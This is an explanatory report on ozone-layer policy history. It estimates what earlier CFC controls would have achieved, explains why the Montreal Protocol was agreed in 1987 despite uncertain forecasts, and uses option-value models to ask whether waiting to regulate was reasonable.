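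The ozone hole would still have formed, because polar EESC in the scenario rises above about 2,000 parts per trillion, the level at which a hole becomes noticeable. But the hole would have been smaller and shallower. It would probably have stopped deepening at about the severity that Farman and colleagues first reported, when about a third of the ozone was lost in spring, whereas the actual loss reached more than half. In reality, polar EESC stayed above the scenario's peak for three decades.

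Delay also added to global warming. Willi and colleagues calculated that the substitutions would have avoided the equivalent of 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1975 and 2000, about 16 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions over those years.

### CFCs made before the warning

Companies had made about 7.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by the end of 1974, according to AFEAS's production figures. Interpolating to fill gaps in the figures gives roughly another 9 million tonnes from 1975 to 1987. So about 45 per cent of the CFCs made before the Montreal Protocol predate the 1974 warning. A two-thirds cut from 1975 would have prevented about 6 million tonnes, or 36 per cent of the total.

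CFCs also take a long time to leave the atmosphere. Willi and colleagues used lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12. With those lifetimes, 37 per cent of the CFC-11 and 60 per cent of the CFC-12 that reached the air in 1974 remain there in 2026.

Calculations by Willi and colleagues show that a rapid but realistic replacement of CFCs would have come too late to prevent the ozone hole. They describe the hole as a legacy of CFCs used well before the 1974 warning, but their calculations do not quite prove this, because the scenario still allows about 3 million tonnes of new CFC-11 and CFC-12 by 1987 and leaves other ozone-destroying gases unchanged. To find out whether the gases already in the air were enough to cause the hole, they would have had to model an end to all emissions in 1975, which they did not do.

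### What the scenario leaves out and what it takes for granted

The scenario probably understates what early action could have achieved, because it changes only the CFCs and HCFC-22. Carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform, methyl bromide and the halons (bromine gases used in fire extinguishers) follow their actual history. These gases contribute a good deal to EESC, which helps explain why cutting CFC use by about two-thirds lowers peak EESC by only a fifth at middle latitudes. A government that was worried about chlorine in 1975 might well have considered controlling methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride next.

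On the other hand, the scenario's start date is very early. American regulators moved quickly by most standards, but their aerosol ban took effect only in 1978. By then the world had already made about 2 million of the 9 million tonnes produced between 1975 and 1987. The scenario also has every country acting together, including developing countries, which accounted for less than 5 per cent of use. In practice, the European Community was still settling for a 30 per cent cut in aerosols in 1980.

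Some of the study's assumptions about technology are also generous. It presents its substitutes as available in the mid-1970s, but several of its examples come from the years after governments signed the Protocol. AT&T announced a cleaning fluid that could replace half of its CFC-113 in January 1988. American carmakers and equipment manufacturers announced recycling machines for car air conditioners in January 1989, and German companies announced a way to halve the CFC-12 in insulating foam that December. Companies might have found these methods sooner if regulators had pressed them, but 1975 or 1976 seems optimistic. The weakest assumption, that all use of CFC-113 could have stopped in 1975, made no visible difference to the EESC results.

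The aerosol cuts are much easier to believe, because some countries made them. Cosmetic and convenience sprays accounted for about 58 per cent of CFC sales in 1976, so most of the early benefit in the scenario comes from cutting them.

Willi and colleagues do not estimate what the substitutions would have cost. They know of no credible cost-benefit analysis from the 1970s, and point out that nobody could have done one without knowing what would replace the CFCs. In hindsight, they think the cost was so small that few consumers noticed the change. They say they are not criticising the course that governments took, since there can be legitimate reasons to wait.

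### How much of this belongs to the American lull

The scenario measures the combined effect of everything the world failed to do from 1975 onwards. It can't show how much damage the Academy's two-year pause or the US lull after 1980 caused separately. The damage from the lull also depends on what would have happened otherwise.

In 1980 the EPA wanted to freeze production. If the whole world had frozen output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 at the 1980 level, it would have made only about 0.4 million tonnes less by the end of 1987, because actual output fell at first. Freezing the faster-growing CFC-113 would have avoided about another 0.4 million tonnes. Together these reductions equal about 5 per cent of all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 made by 1987.

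A worldwide cut of 50 per cent from 1981, similar to what the Protocol later required, would have prevented about 2.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, or 15 per cent of the total. The United States could not have achieved this by itself, so the lull did damage mainly if an American rule in 1981 would have persuaded other countries to agree on cuts sooner. The EPA hoped it would, but calculations of chlorine levels cannot show whether the agency was right.

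### The one-sixth of 1 per cent expected in 1976

The actual delay caused much more ozone loss than the one-sixth of 1 per cent that Tukey's committee had given as the maximum for a two-year pause. Willi and colleagues calculated only chlorine and bromine, so any figure for the ozone loss has to be estimated from their results.

If ozone loss is proportional to EESC, a peak 20 per cent lower would have reduced the record global loss of 5 per cent by 1 percentage point. A second estimate uses the ozone loss around 1987, when EESC was at the scenario's peak level. By 1986 the northern middle latitudes had lost 1.7 to 3.0 per cent of their ozone. If the global loss had stopped at about 2 or 3 per cent, the world would have avoided another 2 to 3 points. This second estimate is probably too high, because particles from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo temporarily made ozone loss worse. A reasonable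 range for the extra loss caused by delay is therefore 1 to 3 points, or 6 to 18 times the committee's figure.

| Case | Extra ozone loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 calculation: halving releases two years late | at most 0.17 points |
| Same calculation, twelve years late | 1.0 points |
| Same calculation, twelve years late and a two-thirds cut | 1.3 points |
| Estimate from later evidence, world average | 1–3 points |
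| Estimate from later evidence, Antarctica in spring | 17 points or more |

Most of the difference in the world average comes from the length of the delay. Twelve years passed between 1975 and the Protocol, six times as long as the committee's pause, and the scenario cuts emissions by two-thirds instead of half. Together, the longer delay and deeper cut raise the committee's figure to 1.3 points. The rest of the difference could reflect chemistry that the 1976 models lacked, or delay that continued after 1987. The Protocol cut CFCs in stages, so actual emissions remained well above the scenario's for some years.

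The missing chemistry matters far more in Antarctica. If early action would have held the springtime ozone loss there to about a third, and the actual loss was more than half, the delay increased the loss by at least 17 percentage points, about 100 times the committee's figure. The longer delay and the deeper cut account for a factor of 8, and the remaining factor of about 13 comes from chemistry that no model in 1976 included.

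The committee therefore estimated the effect on average global ozone quite well. If the damage built up evenly, a two-year delay in halving emissions would account for about an eighth of the total, or 0.1 to 0.4 points of global ozone, a range that includes the committee's ceiling of 0.17. But the committee wrongly assumed that a small change in the global average meant a small change everywhere. By the same arithmetic, a two-year delay would have reduced springtime ozone over Antarctica by about 2 points.

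### How much the answer depends on later chemistry

Someone in 1975 could have done much of Willi and colleagues' calculation of CFC concentrations. The calculation uses production figures, release rates and lifetimes, and the lifetimes they used fall inside the ranges that Molina and Rowland gave in 1974. The finding that early cuts would have left much less CFC in the air therefore depends very little on hindsight.

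Estimating ozone loss from CFC levels depends heavily on later data. The EESC formula uses later measurements of how much of each gas breaks down in different parts of the stratosphere and how strongly bromine attacks ozone. The threshold of 2,000 parts per trillion for a noticeable hole comes from observations of the hole itself. Even the release rates come from fitting the model to decades of air samples, although Willi and colleagues say uncertainty about these rates does not change their main conclusions.

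In 1975 an analyst who correctly predicted the extra chlorine would still have expected much less damage. Willi and colleagues note that forecasters at the time did not expect noticeable ozone loss until the middle of the twenty-first century. The committee's own figures implied that a twelve-year delay would reduce global ozone by about 1 point, with no hole over Antarctica. Estimates made with later chemistry show the damage the delay did, rather than the damage anyone could have expected from it.

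### Why "world avoided" studies cannot measure the delay

The most dramatic figures about CFCs come from studies of the "world avoided", which estimate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. Willi and colleagues include both *The ozone layer* (Prather, Midgley and Rowland, 1996) and later model studies led by Olaf Morgenstern and Paul Newman in this group. The studies assume that emissions kept growing at rates consistent with those before 1987. According to Willi and colleagues, the studies found that ozone would have been severely depleted across the globe by the middle of this century.

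NASA Earth Observatory reports that in the simulation from Newman's 2009 study, ozone over the tropics collapses to almost nothing within six years in the 2050s. The summer noon UV index at middle latitudes rises to 30, three times the level that now counts as extreme. Richard Stolarski, who had run the 329 uncertain forecasts in 1985, was on Newman's team and said the result went a little beyond what he had expected.

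The EPA estimated that full implementation of the Protocol would prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer in the United States, about 1.6 million deaths from skin cancer, and more than 45 million cases of cataracts, according to Willi and colleagues. The agency valued the benefits between 1990 and 2165 at about $4.2 trillion. A study led by Guus Velders found that the Protocol also reduced greenhouse gas emissions by five times as much as the first stage of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would have done if countries had fully carried it out.

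None of these figures gives the cost of delay. Let L be the damage under each course of events:

cost of delay = L(actual controls) − L(earlier controls)

damage avoided = L(no controls) − L(actual controls)

The world-avoided studies calculate the difference between a world with the Protocol and one without it. Emissions up to 1987 are the same in both cases, so the extra CFCs from the years of delay cancel out in the subtraction. The calculation therefore doesn't measure what earlier controls would have achieved.

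The size of the result also depends mainly on decades of assumed growth in emissions. At 3 per cent a year, for example, emissions would be about eight times their 1987 level by the late 2050s. The result therefore measures the damage from never acting, which even the CFC industry did not propose.

The delay caused far less damage than the world-avoided studies project for a world without controls. The 1975 task force's middle estimate was 6,000 extra American cases of the common skin cancers a year for each 1 per cent of ozone lost. At that rate, a delay that added 1 to 3 percentage points to the loss would cause 6,000 to 18,000 extra cases a year while the added loss lasted. The EPA's 280 million cases average 1.6 million a year over 175 years, roughly 100 times as many or more. The comparison is crude, because the periods and populations differ, but it shows that blaming the delay for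 the damage in those studies would be misleading.

### Recovery as of 2026

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the Protocol, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

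In their 2022 assessment, WMO and UNEP expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world, if countries kept their existing policies. They have since published the executive summary of their 2026 assessment and plan to release the full report at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

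If early action had brought recovery forward by 20 to 25 years, ozone would have recovered by about 2020 outside the polar regions and by the early 2040s over the Antarctic. These dates are approximate because Willi and colleagues based their estimate on chlorine and bromine, while WMO's dates are for ozone itself, which also responds to climate change.

The ozone hole's size in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s. WMO (2026) put its maximum shortage of ozone at 36.7 million tonnes, more than a quarter below the average for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that isolates cold air over Antarctica. Newman estimated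 that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

Recovery could also take longer than the 2022 assessment expected. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that manufacturers use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators thought that only about 0.5 per cent would escape and that use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put typical leakage at 3.6 per cent of production. They calculate that continued leakage at that rate could delay recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11. That is about a third of the 20 years that Willi and colleagues think the world could have gained by replacing CFCs from 1975.

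## Why governments acted in 1987 while forecasts were still uncertain

The delay ended on 16 September 1987, when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They accepted cuts even though the forecasts were still unstable. The latest international assessment put the eventual ozone loss at about 5 to 9 per cent, more than twice the Academy's 1984 estimate, and nobody could rule out another revision in either direction.

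### What had changed since 1984

Governments now had a deadline. At the end of the Vienna conference in March 1985, the United States and its allies introduced a resolution asking UNEP to reopen negotiations, with 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. According to *Ozone diplomacy* (2019), European industry opposed the resolution and many governments were unenthusiastic, but Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands helped to pass it.

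CFC production had also started to grow again, and DuPont and the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy had both accepted limits on it. The Alliance, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, announced its support for international controls in September 1986.

The evidence of harm had changed much less. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate years later that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and that the few ground-level UV-B readings had fallen (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). At existing emissions, the models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years. Most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Research aircraft were still flying over Antarctica to find the cause when the negotiators signed, and the first results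 came out about two weeks later.

Governments that insisted on a measured global loss would therefore have had to keep waiting in September 1987.

### Five models and the same set of strategies

In early 1987 the negotiators had a draft treaty, but they had not agreed which gases to control, how far to cut them or when. The EPA had given them an analysis of possible controls based on a single simplified model. Other delegations could not judge how reliable the analysis was because nobody had run the same cases on another model.

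UNEP therefore called seven atmospheric scientists to Würzburg in West Germany on 9 and 10 April. Their report, UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987), covers nine cases based on the draft treaty. The table compares six of them by the CFC emissions they would allow in 2050. The multiples come from adding the report's figures for CFC-11 and CFC-12.

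| Strategy | Share of developed countries' use that complies | Emissions in 2050, compared with 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on CFC-11 and CFC-12 | 80% | 3.1 times |
| Freeze on CFC-11 and CFC-12 | 100% | 2.6 times |
| 25% cut in the main CFCs | 80% | 2.8 times |
| 50% cut in the main CFCs, halons included | 80% | 2.7 times |
| 50% cut in the main CFCs, halons included | 100% | 2.0 times |
| Complete worldwide freeze from 1990 | everyone | 1.2 times |

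Emissions grow even under a 50 per cent cut because the cut applies mainly to developed countries. The EPA assumed that developing countries already used about a quarter of the world's CFCs and would increase their use for decades. The scientists doubted this share and said it had a dominating influence on the results, so they also ran a case with a share of only 10 per cent. Participation also mattered. In the table, a freeze that every developed country obeyed did slightly better than a 50 per cent cut that covered only four-fifths of developed countries' use.

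The scientists compared five models on four of the nine cases. Three were one-dimensional, one was a simplified version of a one-dimensional model, and one also included latitude. For a given strategy, their estimates of ozone loss agreed within a factor of two. In the weakest case, a freeze with 80 per cent compliance, the models estimated losses of 6.1 to 10.2 per cent by 2050. With a complete worldwide freeze, the projected loss stayed below 2 per cent. All the strategies still led to some ozone loss, and the choice of scenario was the largest source of uncertainty in the model studies.

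The scientists warned that agreement among the models did not make their forecasts accurate. The models treated chemistry and sunlight in similar ways, so a new discovery could raise or lower all their forecasts together. Nobody had adequately tested any of the models against the real atmosphere.

### Why comparing policies was easier than predicting ozone

The ranges for the weakest and strictest strategies do not overlap. Every model gave an ozone loss of at least 6.1 per cent under the weak freeze and below 2 per cent under the strict freeze. Negotiators could therefore be confident that the strict freeze would protect more ozone, even without knowing which model was right.

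The earlier formula for ozone loss explains why. Let k again be the ozone lost for each tonne of CFCs in the air, and suppose that strategies A and B lead to stocks S_A and S_B. The difference in ozone loss is

D_A − D_B = k(S_A − S_B).

Revisions to the chemistry change k, the ozone loss per unit of CFCs in the atmosphere, which makes the difference in loss between two strategies larger or smaller. But as long as k is positive, the strategy with the smaller stock of CFCs always has the smaller loss. The stocks depend on emissions and lifetimes, which scientists knew much better than k. Estimates of the increase in stratospheric chlorine under a given strategy differed by less than 10 per cent across all five models.

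A government also has to decide whether the better strategy is worth its cost. If each point of ozone saved is worth v and the stricter strategy B costs an extra c, then B is worth choosing when

vk(S_A − S_B) > c.

If the inequality holds for the lowest plausible k, a dispute over whether k is that value or twice as high does not affect the choice. The size of k would matter if the costs were close to the benefits.

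The same reasoning applies to comparisons between gases. Scientists calculated how much ozone a kilogram of each gas would destroy relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. Two models gave values of 1.0 and 1.1 for CFC-12, and 0.78 and 0.84 for CFC-113. The values for halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, differed more, at 8 and 11.4, but both were far higher than those for any CFC. Governments could use these ratios to add different gases together. *Governing the Invisible Commons* lists the ratios among the factors that made regulation easier.

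Judging by later evidence, the Würzburg forecasts of ozone loss were almost certainly far too low, but their ranking of the control strategies held up. Even under the strict worldwide freeze, chlorine in the models reached 8 parts per billion. The level at the time, about 2.8, was already enough to produce the ozone hole. The models predicted a global loss of less than 2 per cent at 8 parts per billion, yet the northern middle latitudes had already lost about that much by 1986. The models left out cloud chemistry, which made each tonne of chlorine more harmful and so strengthened the case for the stricter strategies.

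A ranking of treaties by their effect on ozone could still be wrong. If one treaty allowed more halons and another more CFC-113, choosing between them would depend on the relative potency of these gases, and the potency of halons was less certain. A process missing from the models could also have reversed the effect of chlorine at some heights, but nobody had found one that would make added chlorine increase total ozone.

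### The EPA's costs and benefits

The EPA published a full comparison of costs and benefits only after the treaty was signed in September 1987, first as a draft that December and then in final form as the *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988). The agency wrote it for the American rules that would carry out the treaty, so it cannot have caused the signing. But it shows how strong the case for controls looked without the ozone hole. The agency assumed in its proposed rule that the hole had nothing to do with CFCs, and the final analysis also left out the Ozone Trends Panel's findings of March 1988.

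The EPA expected that without controls, CFC use would grow until 2050 and at least half of the ozone layer would disappear by the end of the twenty-first century. It estimated that the ozone loss would cause about 178 million extra cases of the common skin cancers, 890,000 melanomas and 3.7 million deaths from the two combined among Americans born before 2075. The agency valued each life saved at $3 million, so prevented deaths account for nearly all the benefits in the table.

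| Option | Benefits to the US (billions of 1985 dollars) | Costs to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on CFCs | 3,314 | 7 |
| Freeze, then a 20% cut | 3,396 | 12 |
| Freeze, then cuts to 50% | 3,488 | 13 |
| Freeze, then cuts to 80% | 3,553 | 22 |
| Cuts to 50% and a freeze on halons (closest to the treaty) | 3,575 | 21 |
| The same controls in the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 |

The option closest to the treaty has benefits about 170 times its costs. If benefits are proportional to the ozone saved, CFCs could have been 100 times less harmful than the EPA thought and the benefits of the controls would still have exceeded their costs.

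That ratio depends heavily on a low discount rate of 2 per cent a year, which gives great weight to cancers many decades away. At 6 per cent, the benefits from prevented cancer deaths were still about 12 times the costs. The Academy's estimate of ozone loss fell by a factor of about 5.5 between 1979 and 1984, and another such fall would cut the ratio from 12 to about 2.2. The benefits could therefore still exceed the costs after another revision as large as the one that had made CFCs seem harmless. They might not if costs were also high, because the EPA's pessimistic cost estimates were about 2.7 times its optimistic ones.

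A CFC freeze alone achieved 93 per cent of the benefits of the treaty-like option for a third of the cost. The further cuts and the halon freeze added $261 billion in benefits at a cost of $14 billion. This was still a good return at a 2 per cent discount rate, but it left less room for error, so it made sense to start with the freeze and leave the deeper cuts for later.

Like the world-avoided studies, the analysis compares controls with never acting, so the ratio of 170 to 1 does not measure how much a government would lose by waiting until 1992.

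### A treaty that governments could tighten

The treaty set limits relative to each country's use in 1986. According to the EPA, it required:

- a freeze on the main CFCs from July 1989
- a 20 per cent cut from July 1993
- a 50 per cent cut from July 1998
- a freeze on halons from about 1992.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. It also restricted trade in CFCs and related products with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join and made it harder for producers to move their business abroad.

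The agreed cuts were smaller than the United States had proposed. In *The Battle of Montreal*, Militello (2019) reports that the American position in November 1986 was a freeze followed by illustrative cuts of 20, 50 and 90 per cent, with regular reviews of the science that could change the schedule or the list of gases. The negotiators kept the reviews and the first two cuts. Expert panels would periodically assess the science, technology and economics, and governments could then adjust the controls.

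These reviews made the treaty easier to accept while the science was unsettled. In 1987 governments had to decide whether a freeze and a modest first cut were better than more growth in CFC use until the next review. They did not need to know the right level of use for 2050, because they could relax or tighten the later cuts as they learned how harmful CFCs were. A treaty with one permanent limit would have required much more confidence in the forecasts.

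Whether a review can become an excuse for delay also depends on what happens when governments cannot agree. The draft that went to Würzburg offered two versions of the later cuts: they would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop them, or only if two-thirds voted to confirm them. If the science were unchanged and the parties evenly split, the cuts would go ahead only under the first version. The final treaty was closer to that version. Militello explains that it made cancelling the last 30 percentage points of the cut difficult and strengthening the controls fairly simple.

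The treaty was easier to tighten than to relax, which also helped companies plan. Producers could expect the CFC market to shrink, even though they did not know how fast. A schedule that might move in either direction would have been a poor basis for investing in substitutes. Benedick thinks the expectation of a shrinking market made research into alternatives profitable.

The original cuts would not have solved the problem. David Fahey, an atmospheric scientist who co-chaired the treaty's scientific panel, said governments had agreed in 1987 "to build a brake pedal", which would only slow the crash (quoted in Colorado Public Radio's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn’t The Political Football That Climate* (2017)). The Würzburg scientists had expected some ozone loss under every strategy, and recommended that the treaty allow a prompt response to significant changes in ozone. After the findings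 of 1987 and 1988, governments used the treaty's revision procedure to replace the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out. According to Benedick, the list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from 8 to more than 90.

### Did the ozone hole bring about the agreement?

Benedick thinks the Antarctic ozone hole played little part in the 1987 agreement, because it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause. Militello also thinks its effect on the talks was negligible. In Epstein and colleagues' summary, the policy scholar Edward Parson attributes the breakthrough to three factors other than the hole: authoritative scientific assessments, a process that brought industry into evaluating substitutes, and a treaty that could adapt.

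Others disagree. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, argues that the hole changed how people understood the problem. They had pictured the ozone layer as a fabric slowly wearing thin, but from 1986 they pictured an unexpected hole, which made the danger seem urgent and held policymakers' attention. The political scientist Karen Litfin also considers the hole important. She believes the negotiations depended most on how people framed and interpreted competing bodies of knowledge, according to a review of her book in India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*. On this view, the hole could make doing nothing much harder to defend even if negotiators left it out of their calculations.

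Benedick took part in the negotiations, which gives his account authority, but he also had a reason to stress foresight, since negotiators get more credit for anticipating a danger than for reacting to a shock. The documents support his account of the calculations but are less useful on motives, because officials who had agreed to set the ozone hole aside were unlikely to cite it as a reason for acting.

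The ozone hole cannot explain the 1987 deadline, because governments had set it before the British paper on the hole appeared. The hole could explain why reluctant governments accepted a 50 per cent cut instead of a freeze, since the United States drew up its proposal for deep cuts more than a year after the discovery. But by then production was growing again and American industry had changed its position, so nobody can isolate the hole's effect. It probably made strong cuts easier to accept, though governments would probably have reached some sort of agreement without it.

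### Scientists, producers and substitutes

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas gives most of the credit for the CFC controls to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. He argues that its members affected how soon and how strictly governments acted, mainly by influencing the United States and DuPont, whose actions then changed the choices facing everyone else. Benedick similarly calls a shared body of data and analysis a precondition for the political agreement.

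Grundmann doubts that scientific consensus persuaded governments. He notes that perhaps the most important report on long-term ozone loss, by the Ozone Trends Panel, came out the year after the treaty, and that even this report established a decline without a consensus on its causes. That is fair for the losses over the northern middle latitudes, though by then the Antarctic flights had settled the cause of the hole. One way to reconcile the two views is to look at Würzburg, where the scientists agreed on how the strategies compared, which was useful to negotiators, but openly said they did not agree on how much ozone the world would lose.

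Commercial interest is a rival explanation. The American aerosol ban had shrunk the market for US producers but not for European firms, and American companies wanted the same rules for everyone. Five companies in four countries dominated world production, so few firms had to change their minds. In a critical review of the CFC phase-out, the sociologist Brian Gareau calls the treaty a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers because the phase-out opened up new economic opportunities.

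In *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges* (2026), the policy scholar Roger Pielke writes that DuPont had identified a replacement refrigerant, HFC-134a, by 1976 and patented a way to make it by 1980. This helps explain why the company could accept controls, but not the timing, since DuPont opposed them for another six years after the patent. A company also has much to do between patenting a process and using it in a factory. Benedick says the treaty's targets were at first beyond the best available technology. Litfin, whom Pielke quotes, describes a circle in which companies would not develop substitutes without regulation, and governments would not regulate without the promise of substitutes.

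American commercial interest also cannot explain why the European Community signed, since European producers had the most to lose. The Community may have signed partly by luck. Haas notes that a committee of the previous, current and next chairs of the Community's environment ministers drew up its initial positions. The committee could support stricter controls once Britain had rotated off it, although Britain could still block them in the full council.

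None of these explanations seems sufficient alone, and *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol* (Grundmann, 1998) reaches the same conclusion. The small number of producers and the possible substitutes made agreement feasible throughout the 1980s. The deadline, renewed growth and the change in the American position better explain why it came in 1987.

### Did action come before consensus?

Pielke was responding to a reference manual for American judges that used CFCs as an example of policy following scientific consensus. He argues that policy came first, and that governments took significant action between 1974 and 1985, while scientists disagreed and official estimates of the danger were falling. He also points out that the manual places the discovery of the ozone hole eight years after Molina and Rowland's paper, when it was eleven. Governments negotiated the Vienna Convention during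 the last three of those eleven years.

He is right about consensus. In *The Ozone Layer*, a philosophical study of the research, Christie (2000) also concludes that the authorities acted before the scientific issues "had really been decided". The claim about falling estimates is weaker, as the dates of the main decisions show.

| Decision | Date | Latest major estimate of eventual ozone loss | New binding cuts? |
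|---|---|---|---|
| US aerosol ban | 1978 | about 7% | Yes |
| European cap and 30% aerosol cut | March 1980 | 16.5% | Yes |
| Vienna Convention and resolution | March 1985 | 2–4% | No |
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | about 5–9% | Yes |

Pielke gives the Academy's 1976 estimate as 15 to 18 per cent, which makes the forecasts appear to fall steadily from the start. The actual figure was about 7 per cent. This correction strengthens his argument about the aerosol ban, because the United States acted on a fairly modest forecast, before the estimates peaked. But it also means that neither the ban nor the European measures of 1980 came while the estimates were falling.

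His best example is Vienna, where governments set a deadline for a binding treaty when the official estimate of ozone loss was at its lowest and the discovery of the ozone hole had not yet been published. The low forecast did not stop them from preparing to act, but they accepted no cuts that year. All three decisions in the table that required cuts came when the latest estimate was 5 per cent or more. Four decisions are too few to prove that the forecasts affected the decisions, but one would expect this pattern if low estimates made it easier to wait.

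## Whether waiting was reasonable on the knowledge of the time

Governments that delayed controls in the early 1980s did not know about the ozone hole, so a fair judgement of their choice has to leave it out. They did know that forecasts of ozone loss had ranged from about 3 to 16.5 per cent, that CFCs last for decades, and that uses other than aerosols were growing. They also had rough estimates of what controls would cost. On that evidence, only some of the waiting was reasonable.

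### When waiting pays

Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more information arrives. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced a version of it, called quasi-option value, in 1974. According to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016), they were studying economic activities that might irreversibly harm the environment, but they thought the idea applied wherever uncertainty, new information and irreversibility occur together.

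A simple model shows how it works for CFCs. A government can impose controls now, or wait a few years for research to show whether the danger is large. Let p be the probability that the danger is large, C the cost of the controls, and u the share of that cost that the government could not recover by lifting the controls later. Let H be the extra harm from waiting if the danger is large. Suppose that the controls are worth having only if the danger is large, and that the research gives the right answer. If the danger is large, waiting costs H more than acting now. If it is small, waiting saves uC. Waiting is therefore better when

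pH < (1 − p)uC.

Suppose the danger is equally likely to be large or small, controls cost 10 units that cannot be recovered, and waiting for research would add 2 units of harm if the danger is large. Acting now means a loss of 10 units. Waiting means a loss of 12 if the danger is large and nothing if it is small, an average of 6, so waiting is better by 4 units. If the probability of large danger is 90 per cent, acting now is better, because the research is unlikely to change the decision. Waiting also has no advantage at even odds if the government could recover 80 per cent of the cost by lifting the controls.

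Irreversibility can therefore favour either waiting or acting. Companies cannot easily recover money spent on new factories, which is a reason to wait, but CFCs cannot be recovered from the air at all, which is a reason to act. An argument that uses option value only against regulation leaves out this second kind of irreversibility, the kind that concerned Arrow and Fisher.

The economist and physician Jeffrey Harris argues in *Environmental Policy Making* that people who prefer to wait often tacitly assume that regulations are irreversible. He gives the weedkiller cyanazine as a counterexample. In 1985 the EPA restricted its use on land where it might reach groundwater. By 1988 tests of 200 vulnerable wells had found no trace of it, and the agency lifted the restriction, though it kept a warning on the label. The CFC freeze that the EPA proposed in 1980 would have been almost as easy to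 relax, because the agency could have issued more permits.

The model also assumes that research never misleads. Suppose instead that, with probability e, research wrongly finds a large danger to be small, so the government never acts and suffers 100 units of harm. In the first example, the average cost of waiting rises from 6 to 6 + 44e, so a 9 per cent chance of false reassurance is enough to cancel the benefit of waiting. These numbers are only illustrative, but governments had some reason to consider the risk of such negative learning in 1980, when the Academy's estimate had just more than doubled in three years.

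### Why uncertainty alone does not favour waiting

In *Climate*, the economist David Friedman argues that uncertainty that will shrink over time is a reason not to act immediately on climate change. This is correct but incomplete. Better information helps a government avoid wasting money, but Mort Webster shows in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy* that the ability to learn later can justify either looser or stricter policy today. A government that expects to learn more about CFCs might limit them now so that it can still keep ozone loss small if the news is bad.

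Uncertainty can also make a danger worse on average. As an illustration, suppose that ozone losses of 3 per cent and 16.5 per cent are equally likely, and that harm rises with the square of the loss. The average loss is 9.75 per cent, and the harm at that loss would be

9.75² = 95.1 units.

The expected harm is the average of the harm in the two cases:

(3² + 16.5²)/2 = 140.6 units.

This is about 48 per cent higher. A government that planned for the average forecast would underestimate the harm by about a third, because the high case adds much more harm than the low case removes. If harm were proportional to ozone loss, the two figures would be equal.

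The square is an assumption, and nobody had measured how total harm rises with ozone loss. But even some reassuring evidence suggests that harm rises faster than the loss. *The Hole Story*, a 1992 article in Reason by the journalist Ronald Bailey, called ozone depletion "less a crisis than a nuisance". He quoted the botanist Alan Teramura, who said he would start to be concerned at a lasting loss of 10 per cent. Teramura had found that one sensitive soybean variety lost a quarter of its yield under the ultraviolet light expected from a 16 per cent ozone loss, while some other varieties were unaffected or did better.

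Uncertainty matters even more if losses below 10 per cent do little harm and larger ones do a lot. The average loss in the example, 9.75 per cent, would then look safe, even though there would be an even chance of a loss well above 10 per cent.

Under the square rule, uncertainty also raises the value of cutting emissions. A cut of a given percentage removes the same share of the ozone loss whether the true figure is 3 or 16.5 per cent. Halving the loss removes three-quarters of the harm in both cases, so it is worth 48 per cent more than if the loss were certain to equal the average forecast. This affects how much a government should be willing to spend, but to decide when to start, it still has to compare the harm from waiting with the money waiting might save.

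### Hammitt's critical probability

James Hammitt of the Rand Corporation studied when to regulate in *Timing Regulations to Prevent Stratospheric-Ozone Depletion* (1987). His *Outcome and Value Uncertainty in Environmental Policy* (1988) presented a method for choosing policy that accounts for what scientists are likely to learn. He estimated how emissions might grow without new regulation, then applied the method to the decision governments faced at the time.

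His later book, *Probability is all we have*, describes the structure in more detail. Hammitt assigned probabilities to the future production of individual chemicals, with separate estimates for before and after 2000, and used an atmospheric model to calculate the ozone loss. He then used the resource costs of control to calculate a "critical probability", compared several possible regulations, and tested how much the results depended on his inputs.

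A critical probability marks the point at which acting now and waiting have the same expected cost. In the simple model above it is

p* = uC/(uC + H).

If the government thinks the probability of a large danger is higher than p*, it should act now. If C is 10, H is 2 and none of the cost can be recovered, p* is 83 per cent. If 80 per cent of the cost can be recovered, p* falls to 50 per cent. Early control is better when it is cheap or easy to reverse, when waiting does a lot of harm, or when strict controls will probably be necessary anyway. Later control is better when early action would waste a lot of money and delay would do little damage.

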